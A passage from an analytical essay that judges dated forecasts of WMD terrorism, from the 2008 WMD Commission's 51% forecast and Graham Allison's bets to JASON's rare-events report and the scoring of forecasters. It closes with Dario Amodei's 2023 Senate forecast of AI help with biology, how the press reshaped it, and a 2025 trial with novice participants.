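The forecasters also drew on one another. In arguing against the political scientist John Mueller, Allison cited what he called the best-informed people who had reviewed the evidence. They included Matthew Bunn, a Harvard colleague, whose model gave a 29% chance of a nuclear terrorist attack within ten years. Allison pointed out that this was identical to the average in Lugar's survey. But Allison had been one of the survey's respondents, and Bunn had to fill in "plausible numbers" for inputs that nobody knew. Allison also cited Buffett, who had recommended Allison's book to his shareholders, and the 2008 commission, of which Allison was a member. If all these people overestimated how easily terrorists could get bomb material,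 for example, that one error would explain every miss, and a critic should count the misses as little more than one.

In his 2018 article, Allison wrote that the absence of a nuclear attack was part of the larger puzzle of why nobody had carried out another attack on the scale of September 11 in the United States. He thought that someone in late 2001 could have got odds of 1,000 to 1 on a bet that the country would go 16 years without a terrorist attack that killed more than 100 people. He doubted that analysts had "a good grasp on the fundamentals". This admission weakens his coin argument. If the same picture of terrorists led experts to expect both conventional mass killing and nuclear attack, and neither came, a faulty picture is a better explanation than bad luck. How much better is hard to calculate, because the two failed predictions are not independent.

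### Did the world act?

The commission's forecast applied only if the world did not act "decisively and with great urgency". If the world did act, the absence of an attack does not count against the forecast and might even be a success for the commissioners. They left unusually good evidence on whether it acted, because Congress extended their work for a second year and they used that year to grade the government.

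The WMD Commission's *Prevention of WMD Proliferation and Terrorism* (2010) appeared in late January 2010, nearly a quarter of the way through the five years. In it Graham and Talent repeated the forecast, including its condition, and gave 17 grades. They gave an F for the ability to respond to a biological attack fast enough to prevent mass casualties. They wrote that developing the necessary vaccines and drugs would cost an estimated $3.4 billion a year, and that the government had provided less than a tenth of that. They also failed Congress for not reforming its oversight of homeland security. They were less critical of nuclear policy and praised President Obama for putting nuclear terrorism at the top of his agenda. But overall, they judged that "the risk has continued to grow" during the previous 14 months.

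They also made the warning more frightening. This report card called such an attack "likely" within "a very few years" and used the phrase about changing "the character of life". The critics in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* objected to that last phrase a week later.

After the commission closed, Graham and Talent founded a nonprofit, the WMD Center, to continue its work on biological threats. The center's *Bio-Response Report Card* (2011) graded the country's ability to cope with six sizes and types of outbreak, from a small attack to a global crisis. Of its 40 grades, 15 were Fs and none was an A. For large-scale attacks, only communication with the public received an overall grade above D. In *The Threat of Bioterrorism*, an editorial published the same year, Graham and Talent said one reason the country was not making more progress was that more than two dozen senior officials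 had some responsibility for biodefense but none worked on it full-time. That October, a witness told the U.S. Senate that the country was still "far from being adequately prepared".

In October 2012, 14 months before the forecast's deadline, the Aspen Institute's *WMD Terrorism* called the biological threat "undiminished". One of its two editors, Randall Larsen, had run the commission's second year and the WMD Center, so this was not an independent opinion. But the report's assessment makes it hard for the commission's circle to argue that decisive action prevented the attack. By their account the government had failed to act decisively on the danger they thought most likely, so the forecast still applied.

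The grades are still a poor measure of whether the condition was met. They covered one government, while the commission had spoken of the world. They also measured compliance with recommendations, so even perfect grades would not have shown that the risk had fallen. In *Randall Larsen and Lynne Kidder on USA bio-response*, Muehlhauser (2014) asked Larsen about a critic who had found some of the 2010 grades too generous. Larsen replied that the critic had misunderstood them, because each grade reflected only what the government had done about a particular recommendation. The A for bioforensics, the science of tracing a germ to its source, meant that officials had finished writing a strategy.

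The worst grades were for response, which begins after an attack. Better hospitals and faster vaccines reduce the number of deaths, but the forecast was about whether an attack would happen. The WMD Center argued that a strong response might also deter terrorists. That is possible, but good American hospitals would do little to deter an attack in another country, and an attack anywhere would have fulfilled the forecast.

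A defender could make a stronger case that the world had acted by pointing to the campaign against al-Qaeda. In 2012 the Aspen group found no sign that al-Qaeda's leaders, who had to concentrate on surviving, were still pursuing a nuclear weapon, though it also thought that early worries about al-Qaeda's nuclear efforts had "tended to be exaggerated". There was progress on nuclear material too. Allison reported that Ukraine had enough for 15 bombs in 2010 and had given it all up by 2012, two years before armed groups seized government buildings in the east of the country. These were real achievements, but the campaign against al-Qaeda was already seven years old when the commission gave its 51%, so only the campaign's later successes can count as a response to the warning.

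### How a condition can protect a forecast

Whether this argument succeeds depends heavily on how demanding the condition is. Allison said his 2004 forecast applied if governments stayed "on autopilot", doing exactly what they were already doing. Governments always change something, so on a literal reading the forecast stopped applying almost at once. The commission's forecast applied unless governments acted decisively and urgently, and hardly anything a government does is decisive and urgent enough to satisfy everyone. Governments did a moderate amount in these years, so the commission's forecast still applied and Allison's did not, although Allison and both men who spoke for the commission wanted the same kind of action.

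Allison's 2018 article shows why such a condition is hard to check. He listed nine developments that had lowered the risk of nuclear terrorism and nine that had raised it, and concluded that "we have been running faster" but also "falling further behind". American military action against terrorists is on both lists, because it killed al-Qaeda's leaders but also made new enemies. Nuclear cooperation with Russia is on the first list, and its collapse is on the second. Allison didn't weight the items, so a reader could accept all 18 and still reach the opposite conclusion by judging that destroying al-Qaeda's headquarters mattered more than everything on the second list.

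A warning can also fail to come true because people act on it, and social scientists call such forecasts self-defeating. Allison's example is President Kennedy's warning in the 1960s that his successors in the 1970s might face a world with 15, 20 or 25 nuclear powers. Mueller treated this as typical alarmism. Allison replied that Kennedy's alarm had led to the diplomacy that produced the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. By 2009 about 40 countries that could have built nuclear weapons had renounced them, and there were "only eight and one half" nuclear states, with North Korea as the half.

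This is plausible, but Kennedy said "I see the possibility", so the small number of nuclear states did not prove him wrong. To show that a warning prevented the event it forecast, a defender has to establish that people acted because of the warning and that the event would probably have happened otherwise. For the treaty, the second point is disputable, because some of the 40 countries may never have wanted a bomb. The commission's defenders also have trouble with the first point, since Graham and Talent spent the following years complaining that Washington was not listening.

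The years without an attack cannot settle whether action worked. Suppose governments had halved the yearly risk in 2009. The chance of no attack by the deadline would have risen from 49% to 70%, so the absence of an attack is only about 1.4 times as probable with the cut as without it. A forecaster who says that one missed deadline proves very little against his forecast must accept that it also proves very little about whether his advice worked.

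The commission could have written a condition that people could check. Its 2008 report contained 13 recommendations and 49 specific actions, and the commission later graded progress on many of them. It could have named the few that would lower the chance of an attack, said how many had to be complete by what date, and given one probability for meeting that condition and another for missing it. With 51% for inaction and, say, 25% for action, readers would have known which number to score and how much the commission expected its program to reduce the risk. They couldn't learn the expected reduction from the single probability it gave.

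### "Right, but early"

When a forecaster says he was right but early, he withdraws the deadline, which was the only part of his claim that anyone could test. His warning changes from "by the end of 2013" to "some day", and no period without an attack can count against that.

A late enough attack would not vindicate him, although many people would feel that it had. Suppose the first attack of the kind the commission described came in 2040. The chance of getting through the 31 years from 2009 to 2039 without one is only about 1.2% at a yearly risk of 13%, but 73% at a yearly risk of 1%. A first attack in 2040 would therefore be between four and five times as probable on the skeptic's view as on the commission's, even though the skeptic thought an attack less likely in any given year. On these figures, an attack before about 2029 would favor the higher estimate and a later one would favor the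 lower, so "right, but early" would be a fair defense only until then.

A forecaster can also renew a deadline openly, as Allison did when he described the decade from 2015 as "the second flip of the coin". This is better than dropping the date, provided that everyone counts all the flips. Suppose a man gives a 51% chance of an attack in each of five successive decades, and one comes in the last. People will remember the last forecast, but his average Brier score is 0.26. A rival who assumed a yearly risk of 1% throughout scores a better 0.17, though he gave the attack less than a 10% chance in the decade when it happened.

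Even Allison did not always give a date. In the same article where he renewed his nuclear deadline, he wrote that it was "simply a matter of when, not if" terrorists would detonate a dirty bomb.

A claim that a forecast was merely early deserves a hearing if the forecaster named steps toward an attack beforehand and some of them have since happened. The commission named one in 2010, when it wrote that al-Qaeda would acquire a biological capability if it recruited skilled scientists. Evidence of such recruits by 2013 would have been a good argument that the forecast was early. The Aspen group reported only that al-Qaeda's effort to make an anthrax weapon had failed and that there was no evidence its ambitions had shrunk.

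Near misses could help in the same way, but only if they involve the kind of weapon the warning is about. Allison mentioned the Christmas Day and Times Square bombers while defending his estimate. Both men used ordinary explosives, so their failures provide almost no evidence about whether a terrorist group was close to a nuclear weapon.

### The limits of forecasting rare attacks

Ten months after the commission published its forecast, JASON, a group of scientists who advise the US government, gave the Defense Department a report called *Rare Events* (2009). The group found "no credible approach" on record for using scientific models to anticipate terrorist attacks with weapons of mass destruction accurately. Its main reason was that nobody can check a model's predictions of an event that has never occurred, and it held that unchecked models "cannot be relied upon".

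JASON thought it unreasonable to try to predict a particular attack, but it did not dismiss estimates of the risk of large attacks over a long period. Seismologists cannot say when the next great earthquake will strike, but they know that earthquakes one step higher on the Richter scale are about ten times rarer, and engineers write building codes on that basis.

Terrorist attacks seem to follow a similar pattern. JASON used a study by Clauset and colleagues of attacks between 1968 and 2006, including 9,101 that killed at least one person. The distribution of deaths fits a power law, meaning that the number of attacks falls by a constant factor each time the death toll rises by a constant factor. On the fitted curve, attacks that kill at least ten times as many people are about 24 times rarer. The probability that a given deadly attack would kill at least 2,749 people, the toll JASON used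 for New York on September 11, is about 0.003%. With some 2,400 deadly attacks per decade, the expected number of that size is 0.068, so the probability of at least one anywhere in the world in the next ten years is about 7%.

Over five years, the same method gives a little over 3%. The commission's 51% was for a different event, since the commission set no minimum number of deaths. But its 2010 wording encouraged people to expect a biological attack as deadly as September 11, and anyone who read the 51% that way was accepting a figure about fifteen times higher than the record of terrorist attacks supported.

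The commission could fairly have replied that the record leaves out the weapons it was worried about, and JASON would have agreed. The curve mixes bombs, guns and knives, each with its own pattern. If terrorists have not yet used a far deadlier weapon, such as a nuclear weapon (JASON's example), the data omit it and the estimate may be much too low. Seismologists can fill such gaps with fault maps and physics, but JASON saw no equivalent for terrorists' behavior.

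Forecasters should still be scored. JASON had met researchers who thought the social sciences should not have to make reliable predictions and should aim instead to understand "possibilities and perhaps" rough odds. It called this misleading, because many scientific models give only probabilities and scientists still test them. It also rejected the suggestion that the threat was too urgent for normal standards. And it warned against remembering only the hits, since a method that is right 1% of the time will probably produce a success if people use it a hundred times. That warning applies to the dozens of predictions Mueller collected, including the few that came true.

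### When the risk itself may change

Years without an attack are evidence against a high yearly risk only if the risk has been roughly steady. The 30 years from 1995 to 2024 without a terrorist nuclear bomb make a constant yearly risk of 10% hard to defend for that period.

That evidence does not automatically apply to a period in which attackers have better tools. JASON used the example of black swans, which Europeans are supposed to have thought impossible until they reached Australia. It remarked that anyone sensible would have hesitated to draw conclusions about Australian birds from European ones. Similarly, quiet years before a technology spreads are good evidence about the old conditions but may have little bearing on the new ones.

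The WMD Center based much of its case on this argument. It recounted that in June 1941 the US Navy concluded, correctly at the time, that Pearl Harbor was too shallow for torpedoes dropped from aircraft. By September the Japanese had found that a simple wooden attachment made the torpedoes work in shallow water, and they used them at Pearl Harbor in December. The story shows that an obstacle can disappear within months, but not how often this happens, because the Center chose a case in which it had, and the attacker was the navy of a great power, not a terrorist group.

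People who argue from new technology also have to decide when it put biological weapons within terrorists' reach. The Center cited a 1999 government study in which people with no background in biological weapons made a large quantity of a harmless relative of anthrax in weapon form. The commission wrote in 2010 that developing and using biological weapons was "well within" al-Qaeda's "present capabilities", though its next sentence made this depend on recruiting scientists. If the means had been within reach since 1999, the quiet years up to 2013 are evidence that something else was holding terrorists back, such as lack of interest or poor organization. If the means were still to come, those years prove little, but the commission had less reason to expect an attack by 2013.

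A few quiet years after a change would not be reassuring either. Suppose a new technique may have raised the yearly risk of an attack from 1% to 10%. Five years without an attack would happen 59% of the time if it had, and 95% of the time if it had not. An analyst who began by thinking the two cases equally likely would still give the higher risk a 38% probability after those five years, and would need more than 30 quiet years to bring the odds against it to 20 to 1. To learn anything sooner, he would have to study events that are more common than successful attacks. JASON proposed collecting records of hoaxes, stated intentions, purchases of restricted materials and failed attempts, and testing whether they rise and fall with the small attacks that do occur.

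## Whether anyone was held to account

To hold a forecaster to account, somebody first has to check the forecast against events. The forecaster may then have to answer for it, and a bad miss may change his standing or how he makes forecasts.

Nobody can be held to account for an undated claim until an attack comes. Cohen's 1999 warning had no deadline, so nobody had an occasion to ask him about it, and five years later Lugar counted him among the specialists whose opinion on such attacks was worth having. Dated forecasts could be checked once their deadlines passed. When Allison lost his bets, he said so in print and explained why he stood by his number, but he then used the same probability in another forecast. Several people checked the 2008 commission's forecast, but there is little sign that its leaders ever answered for it.

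### The people who checked

John Mueller checked the predictions most persistently. His list of terrorism predictions, which he still called a work in progress in May 2012, quotes each statement and gives its source but not the outcome. He also chose the statements himself, and although he included an occasional skeptic, experts who expected nothing to happen were unlikely to appear. Readers therefore cannot use the list to work out how often forecasters were right. It also omits two of the best-known warnings, Cohen's article and the commission's forecast.

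The list is more useful for following one person over time. Bruce Hoffman, a terrorism scholar, appears in it seven times between 2002 and 2011, usually warning that al-Qaeda was still dangerous or was recovering. When the 2004 presidential election passed without an attack, he was among the experts who said that the following months might be more threatening. He hardly ever gave a probability or a firm date, so his accuracy can't be scored even with nine years of statements. Mueller also recorded a rare concession from Rudy Giuliani, who was mayor of New York on September 11. Giuliani told CNN in 2005 that he and every other security expert would have predicted dozens of such attacks over several years, but that "it hasn't been quite that bad."

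Another deadline came from a 2006 survey of 116 foreign-policy experts, more than three-quarters of whom had served in government. *Foreign Policy* magazine and the Center for American Progress asked them how likely an attack on the scale of September 11, using any weapon, was in the United States by the end of 2011. Of the experts, 41% thought an attack somewhat likely, 29% very likely and 9% certain. Three days after the deadline passed, Mueller called this a "79 percent error rate" in *New Year Brings Good News on Terrorism* (The National Interest, 2012) and wanted such people held accountable.

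The security writer Bruce Schneier shared the article with his readers in *Collecting Expert Predictions about Terrorist Attacks* (2012), and some of them saw the flaw in Mueller's figure. One commenter wrote that a likely event can fail to happen, so the outcome contradicted only the 9% who had been certain. Another noticed that "no chance" was a possible answer. Nobody had chosen it, so all 116 experts would be wrong under a strict version of Mueller's rule.

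A proper scoring rule would have been fairer, but the group would still have scored badly. If "somewhat likely" means 60%, "very likely" 85%, and the two "unlikely" answers 40% and 15%, the group's average Brier score is about 0.47, much worse than the 0.25 for an uninformed guess. This covers only one question, and the published figures are group totals, so they don't show which experts to trust less.

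The Cato Institute's critic had brought up earlier failed forecasts in December 2008, before the commission's own forecast could fail. He quoted Mueller's complaint that Allison had repeated his "decade ahead" forecast in 2006 without shortening the decade, which made the end date "an ever-receding target". He thought that before making a new prediction, the commission should have analyzed why similar ones had not come true.

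The charge against Allison is only partly fair. If the yearly risk is constant, the chance of an attack in the next ten years is the same in 2006 as in 2004, so repeating the figure is consistent. Allison had also fixed a date for his bets. But a forecaster who keeps moving the deadline should count the periods that have already expired, and by 2008 Allison's first deadline had passed nearly nine years earlier.

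Mauroni, who took the threat seriously, reviewed the commission's forecast in January 2014. He complained that the government had no viable program against bioterrorism because it had folded that work into its work on natural epidemics, where officials gave priority to the diseases that were killing people. He doubted that good policy explained the lack of an attack. The campaign against al-Qaeda might have deterred other groups, he wrote, or they might never have been very interested or capable. He advised abandoning "rhetorical statements" such as "the threat is real" and the claim that an attack would happen "within the next five years".

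Leitenberg (2018), in *A Review of the Question of Weapons of Mass Destruction (WMD) Terrorism*, looked back over about 25 years and judged the current threat "very low" for all four kinds of weapon. He named Allison and Lugar as the most notorious sources of the prophecies of mass casualties. That is harsh on Lugar, whose respondents on average thought each kind of attack unlikely. Leitenberg was also assessing his own work, since he wrote both of the books he credited with having been right at the time. Because "very low" isn't a number, his critics would have the same trouble scoring his judgment after an attack next year that he had scoring officials.

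He also recalled that about ten years earlier two American officials had told him privately that several terrorist groups were interested in biological weapons. They offered no evidence, and by 2018 he knew of no such groups. He did not name the officials, so nobody else can ask them.

### What officials said after the deadline

None of the people who made these checks spoke for the government. Mauroni came closest, since he directed an Air Force center on weapons of mass destruction, but he presented his opinions as his own. There seems to have been no official review of the commission's forecast.

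The nearest thing to an accounting was a few sentences at a House subcommittee hearing on 11 February 2014, six weeks after the deadline. Susan Brooks, the Indiana Republican who chaired the hearing, recalled the commission's finding that an attack was "likely" by the end of 2013. According to the official record, *Bioterrorism: Assessing the Threat* (2014), she then said that "the attack in Syria was just that sort of an attack". She presumably meant Ghouta, but that attack was chemical and the evidence pointed to a government, so it was not the sort the commission had predicted. The remark is missing from the version of her statement on Vote Smart, a website that collects politicians' speeches, so she may have added it as she spoke. She also told the subcommittee that "the threat is real", which Mauroni had asked people to stop saying five weeks earlier.

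Jim Talent, the commission's vice-chairman, testified before the same subcommittee in April 2015. *Testimony of former Senator Jim Talent* (Talent, 2015) described how the commission had come about, why it had put biological weapons first and what grades it had given. He wrote that there was a good chance that some terrorist groups would keep trying to acquire and use a biological weapon, and that the commission's first report had noted that "they may well be successful". He left out the commission's 2013 deadline and its probability of more than one half, so the warning he repeated was undated.

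The subcommittee's new chair, Martha McSally of Arizona, called a biological attack a "low-probability but high-consequence event" in her opening statement, according to the House Homeland Security Committee's *Strategic Perspectives of the Bioterrorism Threat* (2015). Her witness had spent several years telling people that a terrorist attack with a weapon of mass destruction was more likely than not, and that the weapon would most likely be biological. McSally did not remark on the difference. She was "actually shocked" only that the government had still not carried out some of the old recommendations.

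Talent had lost no standing. McSally introduced him as a senior fellow at the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington research organization, and thanked him for his work. It would have been wrong to exclude him over one 51% forecast that did not come true, but somebody could have asked him what he now thought the probability was, and why.

The next prominent group to take up the subject, a private body called the Blue Ribbon Study Panel on Biodefense, gave no date for an attack in its report of October 2015. Its chairmen were Joseph Lieberman, who had asked Graham and Talent in 2008 how they arrived at 2013, and Tom Ridge, who had said in 2002 that another terrorist attack was a question of when. The panel wrote that biological events might be inevitable but that the scale of their impact was not. "Biological events" includes natural epidemics, so an influenza outbreak would be enough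 to confirm the statement.

Some military writing became more careful. According to a 2018 article from NDU Press, the National Defense University's publisher, a "true WMD" was then probably out of terrorists' reach in all but a few scenarios, though new technology could change this. This is a better kind of statement because it is about the present and includes what could make it outdated. Nothing suggests that the missed 2013 deadline led to this greater care.

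### What a forecaster risks

The National Interest quotes Michael Sheehan, a former counterterrorism official in New York City, as writing that no expert or leader wants to seem soft on terrorism, so "it's always safer to predict the worst". The journalist Dan Gardner similarly argued in *Future Babble*, his 2011 book on expert prediction, that a forecaster looks prescient if the disaster comes and nobody remembers the prediction if it doesn't.

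Let *p* be the probability an official assigns to an attack, *M* the damage to him if he stays silent and it happens, and *F* the damage to him if he warns and it doesn't. He protects himself by warning whenever *pM* is greater than (1 − *p*)*F*, which means whenever *p* is greater than *F*/(*F* + *M*). If a missed attack would hurt him twenty times as much as a false alarm, it is in his interest to warn at any probability above about 5%. A warning with no deadline can never become a false alarm, so *F* is zero and he should warn however small the danger is. The public could then infer very little from such an official's dated warning and nothing from an undated one.

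Few officials are likely to be this calculating. Still, Mueller quotes a 2005 statement by James Loy, then deputy secretary of homeland security, that could hardly be proved wrong: "Any attack of any kind could occur at any time."

Officials have sometimes faced an inquiry over a false alarm. When American forces failed to find the weapons that intelligence agencies had said Iraq possessed, President Bush appointed a commission to find out how the agencies had been so wrong. But the United States had gone to war over that claim, and inspectors could check it because it was about weapons Iraq was supposed to have already. Inspectors can't check a forecast that some group will attack somewhere.

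The 2008 commissioners put a date on their prediction, a risk most officials avoid, and gained little from it. The Arms Control Association reported that the prediction drew "even more attention and criticism" than their recommendations. The next commission could reasonably have concluded that giving a date wasn't worth the trouble.

### Whether false alarms are cheap

Defenders of such warnings can reply that false alarms are worth tolerating, just as people put up with a smoke alarm that goes off when they burn the toast because it may one day save their lives. Graham seems to have seen the forecast partly in this way. In a 2009 talk to students, he called the commission's findings "a shot across the bow" but also repeated that an attack by 2013 was more likely than not, according to GW Today's *Former Senators Warn of Biological Weapon Attack*.

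Even a small risk of a biological attack can justify a good deal of preparation. McSally put the economic cost of an attack at over $1 trillion. At a yearly risk of only 0.1%, the expected loss is $1 billion a year, about what Congress had authorized for BARDA, the federal agency that develops vaccines and drugs against such attacks. This calculation favors spending, since it treats a very severe attack as typical and ignores the damage BARDA could not prevent. But it shows that the case for funding BARDA doesn't require a 51% chance of an attack within five years. If the stakes are high enough, an official can state a low probability and still argue for the money.

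Mauroni objected on practical grounds, writing that alarming statements "aren't resulting in increased resources or attention" and that "it's not 2001 anymore." The record of those years mostly supports him. According to Talent, BARDA had received between a quarter and a half of its authorized money. Members of Congress three times introduced a bill to carry out many of the commission's recommendations, but it never became law. A grant program that helped cities prepare their hospitals had received nothing since 2011. Robert Kadlec, a former White House adviser on biodefense, told Brooks's subcommittee that the subject had not received the attention it deserved (*Testimony of Robert P. Kadlec M.D*, 2014).

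People may have stopped listening because they had heard too many warnings. But Talent blamed some of the cuts on pressure on federal budgets, and Congress might have made them even if there had been fewer warnings. The warnings also came during a decade of heavy spending, which the St. Louis Beacon (2011) put at $65 billion, although the anthrax letters probably did more than any forecast to start it. The false alarms were expensive if that money went to the wrong things.

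### Words with numbers attached

Efforts to make forecasts easier to check are older than any of these warnings. In March 1951 the CIA's Office of National Estimates judged that a Soviet-backed attack on Yugoslavia that year was "a serious possibility". A State Department official asked Sherman Kent, a historian who helped to run the office, what the phrase meant. Kent said he would put the odds at 65 to 35 in favor of an attack, which startled the official, who had assumed they were much lower. Kent then asked the colleagues who had agreed on the wording what odds they had in mind, and their figures ran from 20% to 80%. No attack came, but the range was so wide that nobody could say whether the estimate had been a bad one.

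Kent told this story in his 1964 essay *Words of Estimative Probability*, where he proposed a short list of phrases with a range of probabilities for each. Many of his colleagues disliked the list, and the CIA never made it compulsory. Intelligence Community Directive 203, the American intelligence agencies' standard for analysis, has included a similar scale since 2015.

| Kent's phrase | Kent's range | Nearest phrase in Directive 203 | Range in Directive 203 |
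|---|---|---|---|
| Almost certain | 87–99% | Almost certain | 95–99% |
| Probable | 63–87% | Likely, or probable | 55–80% |
| Chances about even | 40–60% | Roughly even chance | 45–55% |
| Probably not | 20–40% | Unlikely, or improbable | 20–45% |
| Almost certainly not | 2–12% | Almost no chance, or remote | 1–5% |

The directive also defines "very likely" as 80–95% and "very unlikely" as 5–20%, but it doesn't include "more likely than not". If the 2008 commission meant 51%, the standard phrase would have been "roughly even chance", which would have frightened fewer people in a headline about an attack by 2013. Graham and most editors used "likely", which starts at 55%.

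Under Directive 203, analysts must also address the likelihood, timing and nature of an event, and must not avoid hard judgments for fear of being wrong. A warning that an attack is certain, with no date, would fail at least the timing requirement. But the directive applies only to intelligence agencies, and most of the famous warnings came from commissions, senators and former secretaries of defense.

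A scale doesn't ensure that readers understand the words, either. In 2009, the psychologist David Budescu and colleagues tested a similar scale from the United Nations' climate reports. Even with the definitions in front of them, people read the phrases as much closer to 50% than the definitions allowed. They did better when the numbers were in the sentence itself.

### Bets and scores

Governments have been uncomfortable with public bets like those of Allison and of Rees and Pinker. In July 2003 the Pentagon was preparing a market in which traders could bet on political events in the Middle East, possibly including assassinations and terrorist attacks. Two senators denounced it, and the Pentagon cancelled it within about a day. John Poindexter, the official in charge, resigned the following month, though he had already drawn criticism for a plan to search Americans' records for signs of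 terrorism.

Forecasting tournaments caused no such outcry. From 2011 to 2015 IARPA, the intelligence agencies' research arm, paid for one in which thousands of volunteers gave probabilities for about 500 questions on world politics. The organizers graded the answers by Brier score. Philip Tetlock and the psychologist Barbara Mellers led the winning team. They assigned volunteers to different treatments at random, so they could tell which ones helped. Training of an hour or less improved accuracy by 6% to 11%.

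In a ten-month experiment with more than a thousand forecasters, Welton Chang and colleagues held some people accountable for how they reasoned, some for how accurate they were, and others for neither. The accountable forecasters did better than the rest. Those held accountable for accuracy did better than those held accountable only for their reasoning, and their lead grew with time. Directive 203 mostly covers the way analysts reason and write, so on this evidence agencies would gain by scoring accuracy as well. Forecasts are also more accurate when they use numbers instead of words. When Jeffrey Friedman and colleagues rounded 888,328 forecasts to ranges like those in the table, the forecasts became less accurate.

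An intelligence service can check its forecasts against events as part of its ordinary work. David Mandel and Alan Barnes checked 1,514 forecasts from Canadian intelligence reports and found them very good. The analysts' main fault was too little confidence, especially on the questions that mattered most to policy. This is evidence against the idea that everyone in the field exaggerates, although these analysts were writing privately for governments rather than for the public.

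Most questions in these studies were about elections, wars and treaties, and the outcomes were known within months. Nobody has shown that people who are good at such questions are also good at judging the chance of a kind of attack that has never happened. Scoring their forecasts would do little to settle this. If one forecaster gives a 1% chance of an attack this year and another gives 0.1%, and nothing happens, their Brier scores are 0.0001 and 0.000001. The first forecaster thinks an attack is ten times as likely as the second does, but the gap between their scores is far too small to stand out from ordinary forecasting errors.

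Scoring also exposes exaggeration better than complacency. Someone who keeps forecasting a 51% chance of an attack in each five-year period will have an obviously bad record within a few decades if none comes. But if the true figure is 1% a year, someone who says 0.1% will have a nearly perfect record until an attack happens, which may take decades.

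## Dated forecasts of what AI would be able to do

Some warnings about artificial intelligence (AI) and biological weapons are capability forecasts, which predict what AI systems or attackers will be able to do. These are easier to score than attack forecasts, which predict that a rare event (an attack, or deaths from one) will occur. When a capability forecast falls due, researchers can test it by giving people an AI system and a harmless task of similar difficulty and counting how many succeed.

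A forecast of what AI will be able to do can come true without an attack, because an attack also requires somebody who wants to carry it out. American universities award nearly 10,000 doctorates a year in the biological and biomedical sciences, according to Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, yet the anthrax letters of 2001 remain the deadliest biological attack in modern American history. Steph Batalis, a researcher at Georgetown University, told Transformer that having the skill "doesn't necessarily translate to wanting to use a bioweapon".

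A few years without an attack are weak evidence about what AI can do, as they would be for any new technique. An attack would not be conclusive either, because the attacker might be a trained scientist who needed no help from AI, like the man the FBI blamed for the anthrax letters.

### What Amodei told the Senate

Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, made the best-known dated capability forecast about AI and biology in testimony to a subcommittee of the Senate Judiciary Committee on 25 July 2023. *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D* (2023) describes a six-month study by Anthropic and outside biosecurity experts of whether AI could help people misuse biology. Amodei wrote that some of the steps needed to misuse biology required knowledge that nobody could find on Google or in textbooks. The AI systems of 2023 could fill in some of these steps,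 "but incompletely and unreliably".

He then extrapolated to the systems he expected "in 2-3 years" and saw a "substantial risk" that they would be able to "fill in all the missing pieces" unless developers and governments put appropriate guardrails in place. This could greatly widen the range of people with "the technical capability to conduct a large-scale biological attack".

The deadline is the clearest of the five parts of a checkable warning here. Two to three years from the hearing is July 2025 to July 2026, and it is fair to give him until the later date. Place hardly matters, since an AI system that can supply the missing knowledge in one country can supply it in another. The event he forecast is an AI capability, but it is unclear what the "missing pieces" include. They may be only the knowledge an untrained person lacks, or also the manual skill to use it.

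He gave no probability, and "substantial risk" is as vague as the CIA's "serious possibility" was in 1951. He also gave no test for his forecast. This was partly excusable, since he told the senators that the science of testing AI systems was "in its infancy" and asked them to fund it, according to the official record, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2024). The privacy professionals' association IAPP quoted him as saying that without a way to measure the risk, regulation would be "a rubber stamp". His own forecast also lacked such a measure, but even in 2023 he could have offered a rough one, such as the share of untrained people who would complete a safe version of the work with AI help.

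Amodei gave a reason for his dates, while Talent based 2013 on "gut instinct". Amodei roughly measured the power of an AI system by multiplying the number of chips used to train it, their speed, and the effectiveness of the training methods. He thought the number of chips was growing two- to fivefold a year, their speed was doubling every one to two years, and the methods were becoming about twice as efficient every year. Together, these rates imply growth of at least 32-fold over two years and at most 8,000-fold over three. But he did not say how much growth it would take to fill in the missing steps, so his calculation supports a forecast of rapid progress but not a particular date.

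Outsiders could not work this out, because he described the study only at "a very coarse level of detail" and offered senators a private briefing. He had good reason to withhold the rest, since a list of what attackers lack would help them. But as a result, the public never learned how many pieces were missing in 2023 and cannot work out how many are still missing.

The condition interferes less with checking the forecast than the conditions on earlier warnings did. AI companies added guardrails, so a defender could say that the forecast lapsed, as Allison could have said of his. But most guardrails stop a user from getting help without removing the ability from the underlying AI model, and a tester can switch many of them off to see what the model can do. The earlier warnings can't be tested this way, because nobody can rerun the years after 2008 without the campaign against al-Qaeda.

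### How the forecast became one about attackers

The wording began to change before Amodei spoke. In his opening statement, Richard Blumenthal, the subcommittee's chairman, said that several witnesses had "put the timeline at 2 years" for some of the most severe biological dangers, and that it might be shorter. He left out the third year and applied the timeline to the arrival of the danger instead of the risk that AI would acquire an ability.

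Amodei was also less careful in speech than in writing. He left out the condition, and where the written version referred to a wider range of people with technical capability, he spoke of AI "enabling many more actors to carry out large-scale biological attacks". This is still a claim about ability, but a listener could easily have taken it as a forecast of attacks.

The Washington Post's *AI leaders warn Congress the technology could be used to create bioweapons* (2023) opened with the danger of "rogue states or terrorists using the tech to create bioweapons". In the longer version that IBJ, an Indianapolis business newspaper, printed under the same headline, Amodei "predicted that malicious actors could use AI to help develop bioweapons" within two or three years. He had not predicted what malicious actors would do, and the word "could" keeps the sentence from being false, but it makes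 the prediction compatible with any outcome.

| | Written testimony | Spoken testimony | *Washington Post* story |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event | AI able to fill in all the missing pieces | The same, "enabling many more actors" to attack | Malicious actors use AI to help develop biological weapons |
| Deadline | July 2026 at the latest | The same | The same, or "as little as two years" |
| Probability | "Substantial risk" | "Substantial risk" | "Could" |
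| Condition | No appropriate guardrails | None | None |

The Reuters story, Bartz's *US senators express bipartisan alarm about AI, focusing on biological attack* (2023), left out the deadline, the phrase "substantial risk", and the admission that current systems filled in steps only incompletely and unreliably. It did report that AI could not yet help anyone build a biological weapon. The Washington Times (2023) began by stating as a certainty that AI tools "will fuel the proliferation of bioweapons", though it reported the actual forecast fairly a few paragraphs later. Fox News quoted the whole spoken sentence, which shows that the forecast could fit into an ordinary news story.

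### A trial at the two-year mark

The best evidence on the forecast comes from a laboratory trial that ran from 26 June to 22 August 2025, about two years after the hearing. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, gave 153 people with little laboratory experience a set of tasks that together modelled the production of a virus. They randomly assigned 77 participants to use large language models, the AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, as well as the internet. The other 76 had only the internet. Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) completed the core tasks.

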